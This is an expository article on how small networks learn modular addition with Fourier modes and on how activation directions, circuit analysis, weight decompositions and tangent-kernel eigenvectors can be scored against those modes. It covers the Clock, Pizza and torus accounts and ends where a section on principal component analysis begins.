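# Do activation directions, circuits, weight decompositions and tangent-kernel eigenmodes find the same units in modular addition networks?

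## How does a network add numbers modulo p with Fourier modes, and how is a match with them scored?

Modular addition adds two whole numbers, divides the sum by a fixed number p, and keeps the remainder. On a clock, p is 12, so nine o'clock plus five hours is two o'clock. Small neural networks learn the operation from examples, and it has become a standard test case in mechanistic interpretability, which studies how trained networks produce their outputs. It is a useful test case because the networks learn a mechanism that can be written in a few lines of trigonometry, using sines and cosines of the input numbers, called Fourier modes.

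Researchers can test methods for finding a network's parts on a network whose mechanism is largely known. Some methods look for directions in activation space, meaning weighted combinations of neuron outputs that track one property of the input. Circuit analysis traces the weights and activations that carry out each step of a computation. Weight decompositions split the parameters into pieces that add up to the original parameters. A fourth proposal is to use the eigenvectors of the empirical neural tangent kernel as candidate parts. This kernel is a matrix that compares two inputs by how similarly the network's outputs for them respond to small changes in the weights. Whether all four methods find the same Fourier modes depends on what the modes are, how the network uses them and what score counts as a match.

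### The task

The inputs are all ordered pairs (a, b) of whole numbers from 0 to p−1, where p is fixed and usually prime. There are p² pairs, or 841 at p=29 and 12,769 at p=113. The right answer for each pair is a+b modulo p.

The inputs a and b are each one-hot coded as a list of p entries, with a 1 at the position of the number and 0 everywhere else. A simple network reads the two lists joined end to end. This coding does not mark 3 as closer to 4 than to 20, so any ordering the network learns has to come from the training answers. The network outputs p numbers, one for each possible answer c, and its choice is the answer with the largest number.

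Experimenters train the network on a random subset of the pairs and test it on the rest. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer on 30% of the pairs at p=113. Lin (2025), in *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK*, worked at p=29 and trained a network with one hidden layer on 70% of the pairs and a transformer on 50%.

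Networks on this task often fit all their training pairs early but fail on the test pairs until much later, when test accuracy climbs steeply. Alethea Power and colleagues first reported this in 2022 and called it grokking. In the runs of Nanda and colleagues, the climb came after about 10,000 passes through the training data, and only with weight decay (a rule that shrinks the weights at every step) or some other regularisation. But Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, saw it in simpler networks under plain gradient descent with no regularisation.

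### Fourier modes and the four families

A Fourier mode on the numbers 0 to p−1 is a wave, cos(2πka/p) or sin(2πka/p), whose frequency k is the whole number of cycles it completes over that range. The cosine and sine at one frequency place each number a at a point on a circle, and adding b to a turns that point through an angle proportional to b. Adding p brings the point back to where it started, so the addition is automatically modulo p.

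For odd p, only the frequencies from 1 to (p−1)/2 are needed, because a wave of frequency p−k takes the same values at whole numbers as one of frequency k, up to a sign for the sine. Each frequency has a cosine and a sine wave, which makes p−1 waves. Together with the constant function they form a basis, so every function of a is a unique weighted sum of them. The waves are also orthogonal, meaning that multiplying any two different waves point by point and summing over the numbers from 0 to p−1 gives zero.

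A function of the network's two inputs is a list of p² values, one for each pair. Four families of waves matter in this p²-dimensional space. The a family has the waves in a alone, and the b family has the waves in b alone. The sum family has the waves in a+b, such as cos(2πk(a+b)/p), and the difference family has the waves in a−b. Each family contains p−1 waves, so it has dimension 28 at p=29. Waves from different families are orthogonal over the full set of pairs, but only approximately orthogonal on a random training subset. At p=29, the four families cover 112 of the 841 dimensions, and the constant function covers one more. The other 728 belong to waves that mix a and b at unequal frequencies, such as cos(2π(3a+5b)/p), which are not needed for addition.

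### A solution in closed form

Gromov's network has one hidden layer and uses squaring as its activation function. Each hidden neuron adds one weight for the value of a to one for the value of b, squares the sum, and multiplies the result by a separate weight for each of the p outputs. Gromov found explicit weights with which this network adds correctly.

Give the neuron one frequency k and write θ for 2πk/p. Let its weight for the first number be cos(θa + α), its weight for the second cos(θb + β), and its weight to output c cos(θc + γ). The three Greek letters are phases, that is, shifts of the wave along its axis. Squaring the neuron's total gives

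(cos(θa + α) + cos(θb + β))² = 1 + ½cos(2θa + 2α) + ½cos(2θb + 2β) + cos(θ(a+b) + α + β) + cos(θ(a−b) + α − β).

Squaring performs the addition by turning the neuron's separate waves in a and b into a wave in a+b. This is wasteful because it also produces an equally large wave in a−b, along with leftover waves in a and in b at twice the original frequency. *Flat Loss, Evolving Features* (Kumar and Sankaranarayanan, 2026) reports that even in an ideal network of this type, only two fifths of the variation in the hidden layer lies in the sum family.

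The output weights clear away the rest. Multiplying the sum wave by cos(θc + γ) produces two waves of half the size, one in a+b−c with phase α + β − γ and one in a+b+c with phase α + β + γ. Gromov sets γ = α + β. The wave in a+b−c then has no phase left, while every other term in the product still depends on α, on β or on both. Now take many neurons with the same frequency and random phases. The terms that still contain a phase point in all directions and nearly cancel, and the terms in a+b−c add up. What survives at output c is proportional to

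cos(2πk(a+b−c)/p), summed over the frequencies k.

Each of these cosines reaches its maximum of 1 when c equals a+b modulo p. At any wrong answer, cosines of different frequencies take different values. If all (p−1)/2 frequencies have equal strength, the right answer scores (p−1)/2 and every wrong answer scores −½.

A small case makes the effect visible. Take p=7, a=5 and b=4. The sum is 9, so the right answer is 2.

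| Frequencies used | c=0 | c=1 | c=2 | c=3 | c=4 | c=5 | c=6 | Gap to runner-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k=1 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | 0.38 |
| k=1, 2 | −1.12 | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 | 1.60 |
| k=1, 2, 3 | −0.50 | −0.50 | 3.00 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 | 3.50 |

With a single frequency, the right answer scores highest, but only slightly higher than its two neighbours. Adding the second frequency makes this margin about four times as large, and adding the third lowers all the wrong answers to the same score.

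Trained networks come close to this design. Gromov found that their weights were periodic after grokking. The individual phases looked random across neurons, but the combination α + β − γ clustered tightly around zero. Wider networks had more copies of the same frequencies with different phases, which improved cancellation without adding any new kind of feature. At equal width, the trained networks were more accurate than the formula with random phases, presumably because training had adjusted the phases to cancel better than random ones do.

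*Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) restates a theorem proved by Depen Morwani and colleagues about squared networks with at least 4(p−1) hidden neurons. If such a network maximises the margin (the lead of the right answer over the best wrong one, for weights of a fixed total size), then each neuron has a single frequency and phases that obey Gromov's rule, and every frequency occurs in at least one neuron. The theorem covers only networks that maximise the margin on the full set of pairs, and does not establish whether or when training reaches such a network.

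Small changes to the architecture affect the details. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies networks whose neurons apply the same weights to both inputs, which forces α and β to be equal. The leftover wave in 2a then has phase 2α, the same as the output weight, so it does not average out and creates a false peak at c = 2a. A second false peak appears at c = 2b. Both are half as high as the true peak, and the network still answers correctly.

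Squaring is a fair stand-in for more common activation functions. At p=23, He and colleagues trained their network with ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero, and then swapped in other functions at test time without retraining. Accuracy stayed at 100% with squares and absolute values but fell to 4.1%, about the level of guessing, with the identity function. ReLU is half the identity plus half the absolute value, and the identity half cancels across neurons once the phases are evenly spread.

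### The transformer and its key frequencies

A transformer reads the pair as a short sequence, "a b =", and produces its answer at the last position. In the account that Nanda and colleagues gave, whose standing is the subject of the next section, an embedding table first turns each number into sines and cosines at a handful of frequencies. The attention layer and the layer of neurons after it then multiply these together, which yields waves in a+b through the identity

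cos(θ(a+b)) = cos(θa)cos(θb) − sin(θa)sin(θb)

and its counterpart for the sine. The output weights finish by forming cos(θ(a+b−c)) for each frequency and adding the results. This last step is the same interference as in Gromov's network.

The hidden-layer network uses all the frequencies, while the transformer uses only a few, called its key frequencies, which vary between training runs. The main network of Nanda and colleagues used five of 56 possible frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Its embedding table also held a sixth, which the later layers hardly used. Lin's main run at p=29 used two of 14 (1 and 12), and four further runs ended with between two and four. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan trained a transformer at p=113 with different update rules and counted 7 to 13 frequencies when it got half of the test pairs right.

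A few well-spaced frequencies are enough because wrong answers that score close to the right one at one frequency score lower at another. At p=29, frequency 1 alone gives the right answer a lead of 0.02 over the runner-up. Adding frequency 2 raises the lead to only 0.12, since both frequencies score the neighbouring answers almost as high as the right one. Frequencies 1 and 12, the pair in Lin's run, give a lead of 0.62 at equal strength, and all 14 together would give 14.5. A network can also increase a small lead by scaling up its output weights, though weight decay works against that.

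This difference between the architectures affects every comparison of methods. The hidden-layer network uses all the frequencies, which we can know without inspecting it. The frequencies the transformer uses depend on the training run, so a method can identify them incorrectly.

### What counts as the same unit

"The same units" could refer to objects of several sizes. The smallest is a single wave, such as cos(2π·3a/p). The cosine and sine of one frequency in one argument span a frequency plane, which contains every wave of that frequency in that argument, whatever its phase. A family is the set of all planes for one argument. A unit can also be a cluster of neurons that respond to the same frequency. Nanda and colleagues sorted 433 of their 512 neurons into such clusters, with 44 neurons in the cluster for frequency 14.

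A single cluster contains waves from several families. In Gromov's network, after squaring, each neuron of frequency k carries a wave in the sum of the inputs, a wave in their difference and two leftover waves at the doubled frequency. Because the neurons' phases vary, the whole cluster spans four planes and a constant, which makes nine dimensions. A method that returns one piece per cluster and one that returns one piece per plane could therefore both be right about the network but disagree on how many parts it has.

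Single waves make poor units for a comparison because their phases are arbitrary. A shifted cosine is a mixture of the plain cosine and the plain sine:

cos(θa + α) = cos(α)·cos(θa) − sin(α)·sin(θa).

He and colleagues used this relation to calculate a size and a phase from each neuron's weights. They found that the phases within a frequency group are spread almost evenly around the circle, so the network has no preferred axis within the plane. The task doesn't single out an axis either, because replacing every a with a+1 and every answer c with c+1 leaves the problem unchanged but rotates each wave in a by the angle θ.

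If one method returns cos(θa) and another returns cos(θa + α), their cosine similarity is cos(α), which is 1 at a shift of zero, 0.71 at 45 degrees and 0 at 90 degrees. Comparing single waves can therefore give a score of 0 even when both methods have found frequency k. If each method supplies two independent waves of that frequency, both pairs span the same plane, and comparing the planes gives a match regardless of phase. Eigenvectors raise the same problem. If a cosine and a sine have equal eigenvalues, any rotated pair from their plane is an equally valid pair of eigenvectors, and which pair a computer returns depends only on the numerical routine.

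The methods also return different types of object, so comparing them requires a common format, such as a list with one number for each of the p² input pairs. An eigenvector of the tangent kernel already has this form when the kernel covers all pairs and a single output. A neuron's activations over all pairs are also such a list. For a direction in activation space, projecting the activations for every pair onto it gives the list. Pieces of weight matrices must be converted, for example by measuring how strongly each input pair activates the piece.

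### The overlap score

With everything in that format, comparing two sets of features becomes a matter of comparing two subspaces of a space with N = p² dimensions. Choose an orthonormal basis u₁, …, u_m for the subspace that a method has found and another, v₁, …, v_n, for the Fourier modes in question. The overlap score is the sum of all squared inner products between the two bases:

S = Σᵢ Σⱼ (uᵢ · vⱼ)².

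Lin calls the same quantity a squared Frobenius norm. Rotating either basis within its own subspace leaves the score unchanged, as it should, because the phases are arbitrary. The score is 0 when the subspaces are orthogonal and equals the smaller of m and n when one subspace contains the other.

A score halfway up the scale can mean either that half of the modes match perfectly or that all of them match halfway. A set of vectors can also score high simply because it is large. For example, all 841 basis vectors at p=29 would score a perfect 28 on every family.

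The second point is the reason for comparing each score with its chance level. Take a unit vector u that points in a random direction in N dimensions. Its squared inner products with the members of any orthonormal basis add up to 1, and by symmetry they all have the same average, so each averages 1/N. The score for m random directions against n fixed modes has m·n such terms, and its expected value is

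m·n / N.

For 56 vectors and one complete family at p=29, this gives 56 × 28 / 841 = 1.86, out of a maximum of 28. Lin compared blocks of 56 kernel eigenvectors with the families. Blocks of random vectors, included as controls, scored 1.83 and 1.80.

Kumar and Sankaranarayanan used the same reasoning for hidden-layer features. A single random direction with its mean removed has an expected share of 1/(p+1) in the sum family, but they warn that this is a geometric result and does not predict how untrained networks behave. Their runs at p=31 support the warning. The formula gives 0.031, but networks that had fitted their training pairs and did not yet generalise had a share of only 0.018 to 0.020. A network's features are not drawn uniformly from the whole space, because the input coding and architecture shape them. A score far above m·n/N therefore rules out pure noise but leaves many other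 explanations possible.

### Complete families and key frequencies

One of those other explanations always holds, because every function of a+b with mean zero is a combination of sum modes, whether or not it looks like a wave. This limits what a match with a whole family can establish. The functions of a+b form a space of dimension p, with one dimension for each value the sum can take, and requiring the mean to be zero removes one dimension. The sum family consists of p−1 orthogonal waves in the remaining (p−1)-dimensional space, so it spans that space.

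The answer labels are functions of this kind. For each answer c, take the function that is 1 when a+b equals c modulo p and 0 otherwise, and subtract its average, 1/p. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan write out the expansion, which in real form is

[1 if a+b = c, else 0] − 1/p = (2/p) · Σ cos(2πk(a+b−c)/p), with k running from 1 to (p−1)/2.

Centred labels and sum modes therefore span the same subspace, so any set of features has exactly the same overlap with the centred labels as with the complete sum family. One can compute this overlap without sines or cosines by averaging each feature over all pairs with the same sum, subtracting the overall mean, and measuring how much of the feature remains. *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks* (2023) uses the centred label as the training target for Gromov's network, so the outputs of a network that fits this target span the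 sum family.

A hidden layer at p=29 could have one neuron for each of the 29 answers, active only on the input pairs with that sum. Such a layer works like a lookup table, and none of its neurons has a frequency, but its centred activations still score 28 out of 28 on the sum family.

The a and b families have the same property. The complete a family contains every mean-zero function of a, including the centred one-hot inputs, so the raw input coding matches it perfectly before any training. A match with the difference family is slightly more informative. Neither the inputs nor the labels contain a−b, so a strong match shows that something in the network has combined the two numbers in that way, but not whether it uses waves.

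A test that depends on Fourier modes has to separate the frequencies. In the hidden-layer network, one can check whether each neuron or component stays within a single frequency plane, which the score for a whole family does not show. In the transformer, one can apply the overlap score to the key frequencies alone. With two key frequencies at p=29, their sum modes span 4 of the family's 28 dimensions, and a method that only finds functions of a+b would not be expected to pick out those 4.

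The chance level for this test should be higher than m·n/N, because the alternative to rule out is arbitrary functions of a+b rather than random directions among 841. Four random directions within the sum family would score 4 × 4 / 28 = 0.57 on the key modes, out of a possible 4. By the same formula, 28 directions would get the full score of 4, so the test works only for methods that return few directions, about as many as there are key modes.

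## Is the circuit account of these networks settled enough to serve as ground truth?

Testing a method on modular addition requires knowing the right answer. That answer comes from circuit analysis, which is one of the four methods under comparison, so its reliability affects how we judge the other three. Researchers largely agree on which frequencies a trained network uses and which neurons carry them, but they still disagree about how the network combines the angles for a and b.

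### Evidence from the original transformer

The transformer that Nanda and colleagues analysed has four attention heads, which copy information about a and b to the last position, followed by 512 neurons. Almost everything that affects the output passes through the neurons, and cutting the path around them left accuracy unchanged. The network's scoring of answers can therefore be described by a single matrix with a row for each of the 113 answers and a column for each neuron. They took the Fourier transform of this matrix over the answers and found that the five key frequencies made up nearly all of it, leaving a remainder with less than 0.55% of the matrix's norm. Each frequency has a cosine and a sine, so the output depends almost entirely on 10 directions in the 512-dimensional space of neuron activations.

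Nanda and colleagues found that, along each of those 10 directions, a single wave in a+b of the right frequency explained between 93.2% and 98.2% of the variance in the activations. At frequency 14, for example, the largest terms along the cosine direction were 44.6·cos(θa)cos(θb) − 43.6·sin(θa)sin(θb), where θ is again 2πk/p. If the two coefficients were equal, this would be an exact multiple of cos(θ(a+b)). A sum of five waves in a+b−c, each with one fitted strength, explained 95% of the variance in the 113³ (about 1.4 million) final scores.

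Nanda and colleagues assigned a neuron to a frequency cluster if a second-degree polynomial in the sines and cosines of one key frequency explained more than 85% of the variance in its activation. Of the 512 neurons, 433 met this threshold. The neurons in each cluster affect the output only through waves of that cluster's frequency.

Because a good fit does not prove that the network depends on the fitted structure, Nanda and colleagues altered the network and measured its test loss, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the right answer. Giving all 113 answers equal probability produces a loss of 4.73.

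| Change to the network | Test loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace the 433 fitted neurons with their polynomials | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the sum waves of the key frequencies in the neurons | 5.5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Keep only the 10 output directions | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Remove the 10 output directions | 5.27 |
| Keep only the key frequencies in the final scores | 7.2 × 10⁻⁸ |

Removing the 10 directions had the most dramatic effect in the table, but it is the least informative test. The output matrix contains almost nothing besides those directions, so removing them leaves the output layer with almost no input it can use, and the network was bound to fall to the level of guessing. Keeping only the sum waves in the neurons is a better test. The neurons carry much else, including waves in a and b alone, and removing all of that lowered the loss by 77%. Replacing the 433 neurons with their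 polynomials also supports the account, but that test left the other 79 neurons unchanged, so it provides no evidence about them.

Nanda and colleagues also found that the loss rose considerably when they removed any one of the five key frequencies from the final scores, but not when they removed any one of the other 51. Four more training runs gave similar results, with three or four key frequencies each. In those runs, removing all the key frequencies raised the loss to between 6.5 and 11, and removing everything else cut it to less than a third of its original value.

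Networks trained with dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, were an exception to this pattern. Their input and output tables were not sparse in frequency, so researchers cannot always read the key frequencies directly off the tables of a network that solves the task.

### Removal tests in other networks

A recurrent network reads a, b and the equals sign one after another, updating an internal state at each step, and has no attention heads. Rangamani (2025), in *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks*, trained one at p=113 with a state of 256 numbers. The same six frequencies (6, 15, 20, 29, 47 and 54) dominated its input table, internal states and output weights, although the design did not force the input and output weights to match.

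Removing any one of the six from the output weights left accuracy at 99.4% or higher. Rangamani then removed them one after another. Accuracy was 100% with two removed, 87.3% with three, 28.3% with four, 6.2% with five and 0.885%, the level of guessing, with all six.

This result can be consistent with the transformer's, where every key frequency mattered, because Nanda and colleagues measured loss and Rangamani measured accuracy. Loss rises as soon as the right answer's lead shrinks, whereas accuracy changes only when another answer overtakes it. A frequency can therefore be part of the mechanism even if removing it alone changes no answers. Someone who removed one component at a time and counted errors would wrongly dismiss all six frequencies in the recurrent network. Rangamani could also separate the frequencies cleanly only at the output. In earlier layers, removing everything tied to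 one frequency weakened others too, so the causal evidence is strongest for the output weights.

*Grokking Can Be Steered* (Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues, 2026) reports removal tests on networks with two hidden layers at p=31, trained with two of the learning rules it compares (ways of computing and applying weight updates). The researchers ranked the 15 possible frequencies by their strength in the first-layer weights, then kept or removed either the strongest six or a random six. Under ordinary training, accuracy was 86% after keeping the strongest six and 40% after keeping a random six. Removing the strongest six left 19%, compared with 62% for a random six. The gaps were smaller under the other rule, which gives every neuron a learning signal of the same size, at 69% against 43% for keeping six frequencies and 46% against 71% for removing six.

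Removing random frequencies is a useful but imperfect control. The strongest frequencies make up more of the weights by definition, so removing them changes the weights more than removing random ones does. Even a network without a Fourier mechanism would probably show some gap between the two results. A control that removed equally large pieces of the weights in another basis would distinguish the effect of a Fourier mechanism from the effect of removing more of the weights.

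For most of the other learning rules, Sager and colleagues relied on how well waves in a+b−c fit the final scores. Across all rules, these waves explained 42% to 90% of the variance, compared with 95% in the original transformer. For the two rules with removal tests, they also report that the fitted waves alone classify every held-out pair correctly. But if the fit used all 15 frequencies, as the description suggests, a lookup table that gets its training pairs right would also pass this test. Such a fit can reproduce any function of a+b−c, so it amounts to averaging the scores over all cases with the same a+b−c. When the training pairs are right, that average is highest where c equals a+b, so the fitted function classifies every pair correctly. The removal tests support a dependence on particular frequencies, but the claim that every learning rule produces the same algorithm has less support.

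Their main finding is that training with equal learning signals uses more neurons than ordinary training. Ordinary training used the equivalent of about 154 of the 256 neurons in the first hidden layer, judged by the size of their outgoing weights, and average test accuracy was 99.8%. With equal learning signals, the count rose to about 254 and average accuracy was 97.6%. The size of a frequency's cluster therefore depends on the training procedure as well as the task.

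### Clock and Pizza

The dispute over the algorithm is about what the neurons receive. Ziqian Zhong and colleagues argued in 2023 that transformers learn one of two circuits, which they named the Clock and the Pizza. They varied the attention layer and associated the Clock with the usual learned attention, in which the weights given to a and b depend on the input, and the Pizza with uniform attention, in which the weights are constant. *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) disputes the distinction and restates both circuits as formulas.

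In a Clock, the attention layer has already added the angles, and for each frequency the neurons receive the point

(cos(θ(a+b)), sin(θ(a+b))).

This point lies on a circle, and its position depends only on the sum. Getting there requires multiplication, because cos(θ(a+b)) contains products such as cos(θa)cos(θb). In a Pizza, the attention layer only adds the two input vectors, so the neurons receive

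(cos(θa) + cos(θb), sin(θa) + sin(θb)) = 2cos(θ(a−b)/2) · (cos(θ(a+b)/2), sin(θ(a+b)/2)).

All pairs with the same answer lie on one line through the centre, and their distance from the centre depends on a−b. The points for all pairs fill a disc. At p=59 and frequency 1, two equal numbers give a point at distance 2 from the centre, while two numbers 29 apart give a point at distance 0.05. This frequency contributes almost nothing for a pair that close to the centre, so the network has to use other frequencies to compute the answer.

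The neurons of a Pizza still have to double the half angle to get the full angle, θ(a+b). Suppose a neuron takes the absolute value of the point's coordinate along some axis. As a function of the half angle x, its output is proportional to |cos(x)|, whose largest non-constant Fourier component is cos(2x), and 2x is the full angle. In the version that Sager and colleagues test, one frequency of a Pizza contributes |cos(θ(a−b)/2)|·cos(θ(a+b−c)) to the score for answer c, while a Clock contributes only the second factor.

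Zhong and colleagues measured this difference at the output using distance irrelevance, which is the variation in the right answer's score among pairs with the same a−b, divided by its total variation. A value near 1 means that a−b hardly affects the score. They reported 0.85 for a Clock network and 0.17 for a Pizza network, and put the dividing line at 0.6.

The original transformer is the standard example of a Clock, yet the measurements that Nanda and colleagues made of its attention heads fit that label only in part. Each head's attention to a is close to one half plus a difference of waves at a single frequency, which is 35 for one head, 52 for another and 42 for the remaining two. The heads at 35 and 52 multiply these weights by input waves of their own frequency, which gives products of the kind a Clock needs. The two heads at 42 behave differently. They copy nearly the same vectors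 but have opposite attention patterns, so where one gives weight w to a and 1−w to b, the other gives 1−w to a and w to b. Writing V(a) and V(b) for the vectors they copy, their combined output is

wV(a) + (1−w)V(b) + (1−w)V(a) + wV(b) = V(a) + V(b).

This is the plain sum used in the Pizza algorithm, and it contains all five key frequencies. The attention layer therefore multiplies waves at only two of the five, and the neurons have to compute the products for frequencies 14, 41 and 42. Nanda and colleagues had attributed the multiplication to the attention layer and the neurons together, so the finding conflicts more with the later Clock label than with their description.

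### The Chinese Remainder account

Gavin McCracken and colleagues proposed in 2025 that all these networks use a single scheme, an approximate version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem. The theorem lets one recover a number from its remainders. For example, several numbers from 0 to 14 leave remainder 2 when divided by 3, but only 8 also leaves remainder 3 when divided by 5. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues build on McCracken's 2025 proposal in a paper with him as joint first author.

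A prime p has no smaller factors that could be used to take remainders, but a wave can give an approximate remainder. At p=113, a wave of frequency 14 repeats about every 8 numbers. Nanda and colleagues calculated that this frequency gives an answer 8 away from the correct one 0.998 of the maximum score, so it hardly distinguishes the two. Frequency 35 gives the same wrong answer −0.990, which rules it out. If a network combines frequencies in this way, the number it needs grows only with the logarithm of p.

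The proposal explains how the computation is divided among frequencies, and it is compatible with either the Clock or the Pizza algorithm within each frequency. It fits transformers with three to five key frequencies better than it fits some other networks trained on this task. For example, the 512 neurons that He and colleagues trained at p=23 cover all 11 available frequencies.

McCracken and colleagues also disagree with Nanda and colleagues about the neurons. They found that separate waves in a and b, without products, describe first-layer neurons best, and that only later layers need products. Nanda and colleagues fitted second-degree polynomials, which include products. Part of this disagreement may arise because Nanda and colleagues fitted the neurons' outputs, after ReLU, while the simpler form describes the inputs to ReLU. Applying ReLU to a sum of waves creates products, so both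 descriptions can be true of the same neuron.

### Discs and tori

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues start from this simpler form. They assume that, before ReLU, each neuron in a frequency's cluster computes

cos(θa + α) + cos(θb + β),

with phases α and β that vary between neurons. They also assume that the two phases have the same distribution, which is plausible because swapping a and b does not change the answer. Their theorem gives the shape that all the neurons of one cluster form together, and it has two cases.

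If α equals β in every neuron, the expression expands to

cos(α)·[cos(θa) + cos(θb)] − sin(α)·[sin(θa) + sin(θb)].

If the phases match, every neuron is a mixture of the same two functions. The table of activations, with a row for each input pair and a column for each neuron, has rank 2, and the two functions are the coordinates of the Pizza disc. If the phases differ, the functions of a and b are no longer combined in a fixed way. Each neuron is a mixture of cos(θa), sin(θa), cos(θb) and sin(θb), and the table has rank 4. These four coordinates place a on one circle and b on another, and all such pairs of points form a torus, the surface of a ring. Adding the coordinates of the two circles flattens the torus into the disc.

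These assumptions rule out a Clock, because the assumed form has no wave in a+b before the ReLU. The theorem follows almost directly from the addition formula for cosines, so the case against the Clock depends on whether real neurons have this form.

To check, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues trained networks at p=59 and downloaded two trained transformers published by Zhong and colleagues, one labelled Clock and one Pizza. They applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which activations vary most, to one frequency cluster from each network. In the Clock, the Pizza and a simple network that adds the two input vectors, two directions explained more than 99% of the variance, as expected for the disc. In a simple network that receives the two vectors side by side, four directions each explained about 25%, as expected for the torus.

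The percentages also indicate how closely the phases agree. If a neuron's two phases differ by δ, the share of its variance outside the disc is sin²(δ/2). When this share averages less than 1%, the phases typically differ by less than about 11 degrees. If the phases were unrelated, half the variance would lie outside the disc on average, which matches four directions of 25% each.

Of the three discs, only the one in the Clock network is a real discovery. The simple network and the uniform-attention network both add the two vectors before the neurons receive them, so every neuron's response has to be symmetric in a and b. The Clock network's learned attention does not force this symmetry. The Clock network's neurons also respond most strongly when a and b are close together, which Zhong and colleagues had considered the mark of a Pizza.

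Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026) support this finding in *Assign and Add*, where they trained a two-layer transformer with learned attention on additions modulo 59 in which letters could stand for numbers. The input to its neurons almost matched the plain sum of one vector for each number. When given these plain sums for all pairs, the neurons and output layer alone gave the right answer 99.94% of the time. Because the same matrix produces both vectors, the two phases in each neuron have to be nearly equal, as they are in a disc. The detailed analysis covers a single training run.

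Sager and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They measured distance irrelevance between 0.976 and 0.990 in all their networks and concluded that none of them is a Pizza. But these networks receive the two numbers side by side, the same design in which Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found a torus. In a torus with evenly spread phases, different neurons respond weakly at different values of a−b, so the dependence on a−b averages out over many neurons. The output then looks like that of a Clock, even though the layer before the neurons does no multiplication. High distance irrelevance can therefore rule out a Pizza, but it is not enough to distinguish a Clock from a torus.

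Some of the dispute remains open. Distance irrelevance was 0.85 in the Clock network and 0.17 in the Pizza network, even though the clusters taken from them have the same shape before ReLU, so the difference must arise elsewhere, perhaps in other clusters or in the output weights. The transformer of Nanda and colleagues has two heads that multiply waves, so its clusters at frequencies 35 and 52 could differ from its other three. A shared disc is good evidence that learned attention often behaves like simple addition, but it does not establish that the complete circuits are identical.

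### Doubled phases and majority voting

A small network with shared input weights has a disc by design, and its remaining steps are easier to follow. He et al. trained such a network on all 529 input pairs at p=23. A neuron with input phase φ has output phase 2φ, which is Gromov's phase rule when the two input phases are equal.

The doubling follows from the geometry of the disc. Before ReLU, the neuron's value is proportional to cos(θ(a+b)/2 + φ). Its output contains a wave at twice that angle, cos(θ(a+b) + 2φ), and an output weight with the same phase leaves a wave in a+b−c with no phase, as in Gromov's network. Gromov and colleagues call the cancellation of the remaining terms majority voting, because each neuron's output is a noisy vote for the right answer.

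The cancellation works only if waves with the phases φ, 2φ, 3φ and 4φ each average to zero. He et al. checked all four within a frequency group and found averages close to zero. The neurons also had nearly equal weight sizes, so no single neuron dominates the output.

This result affects what counts as a part of the network. A single neuron gives an unreliable answer, and its phase varies arbitrarily between training runs. The cluster is the smallest group whose output is a clean wave in a+b−c, apart from weaker false peaks at 2a and 2b caused by shared input weights. A method that returned 512 separate neurons would describe the network correctly but miss the clusters that produce these waves.

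### What a method can be graded on

The frequencies are the safest part of the circuit account to use as ground truth, as long as they are listed separately for each layer. In the original transformer, a method should find six frequencies in the input table, including one that the later layers hardly use, and five in the output weights. Every account of the algorithm includes waves in a+b at the key frequencies after the neurons, so we can grade a method on whether it finds the planes those waves span without deciding which account is right.

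Assigning neurons to frequencies is also a fair test, but only within one trained network. A grader should exclude or separately report neurons that no single frequency describes well, such as the 79 in the original transformer. The number of neurons in a cluster is a poor target because it changes with the learning rule. Based on results from the recurrent network, a grader who tests a method's components by removing them should probably remove them in groups and measure loss as well as accuracy.

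The right answer upstream of the neurons depends on the network's geometry. For one frequency, the three possible geometries have the following overlap scores with the complete mode families.

| Shape before the neurons | Dimensions | Overlap with sum family | Overlap with a family | Overlap with b family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clock circle | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Pizza disc | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Torus | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

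A method that reports waves in a+b at this point in the network would be graded correct if the network were a Clock and incorrect if it were a disc. A network's label in the literature does not reliably show which it is, because the published Clock network turned out to contain a disc. A grader therefore has to measure the shape in the network under test, one frequency cluster at a time. Principal component analysis of the activations before ReLU can distinguish a disc from a torus, but it cannot by itself distinguish a disc from a Clock circle, because both have two dimensions. To separate those two, the grader also has to check whether the two leading components vary with a−b when a+b is fixed.

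## Do directions in activation space separate the frequencies?

Nanda and colleagues found ten output directions in the original transformer that separate its frequencies almost perfectly. But they did so by taking a Fourier transform of the output weights, which assumes that the network works with waves. A method has to find such directions without that assumption to be useful on a network whose parts are unknown.

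The simplest candidates are the neurons, since each neuron is a direction along one coordinate axis. Most neurons in the original transformer fit a single frequency, and *Grokking vs. Learning* (2025) reports the same pattern in another small network trained to add. A method that rotates the axes should therefore separate the frequencies at least as well as the unrotated neurons. This baseline exists only in layers of neurons. The embedding table and the attention layer write to a shared vector of 128 numbers, the residual stream, whose coordinate axes have no special role.

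### Linear probes

A linear probe is a weighted sum of activations, fitted by regression to reproduce a chosen function of the input. A probe for cos(θa) can succeed even if the network never uses that wave. The transformer's embedding table gives each of the 113 input numbers a a vector with 128 entries. If those 113 vectors are linearly independent, every function of a is exactly some weighted sum of the entries, including waves at all 56 frequencies. Weight decay shrinks the signals at unused frequencies, but regression can scale them back up.

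Probing the neurons is a stricter test because there are 12,769 input pairs and only 512 neurons. By the chance formula for overlap scores, 512 random directions would reproduce only about 4% (512/12,769) of the variance of a wave in a+b.

Nanda and colleagues avoided the problem by starting from directions that the output weights use. Their fits therefore describe information that the network passes on to its output, not just information that a probe could extract.

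### Principal component analysis

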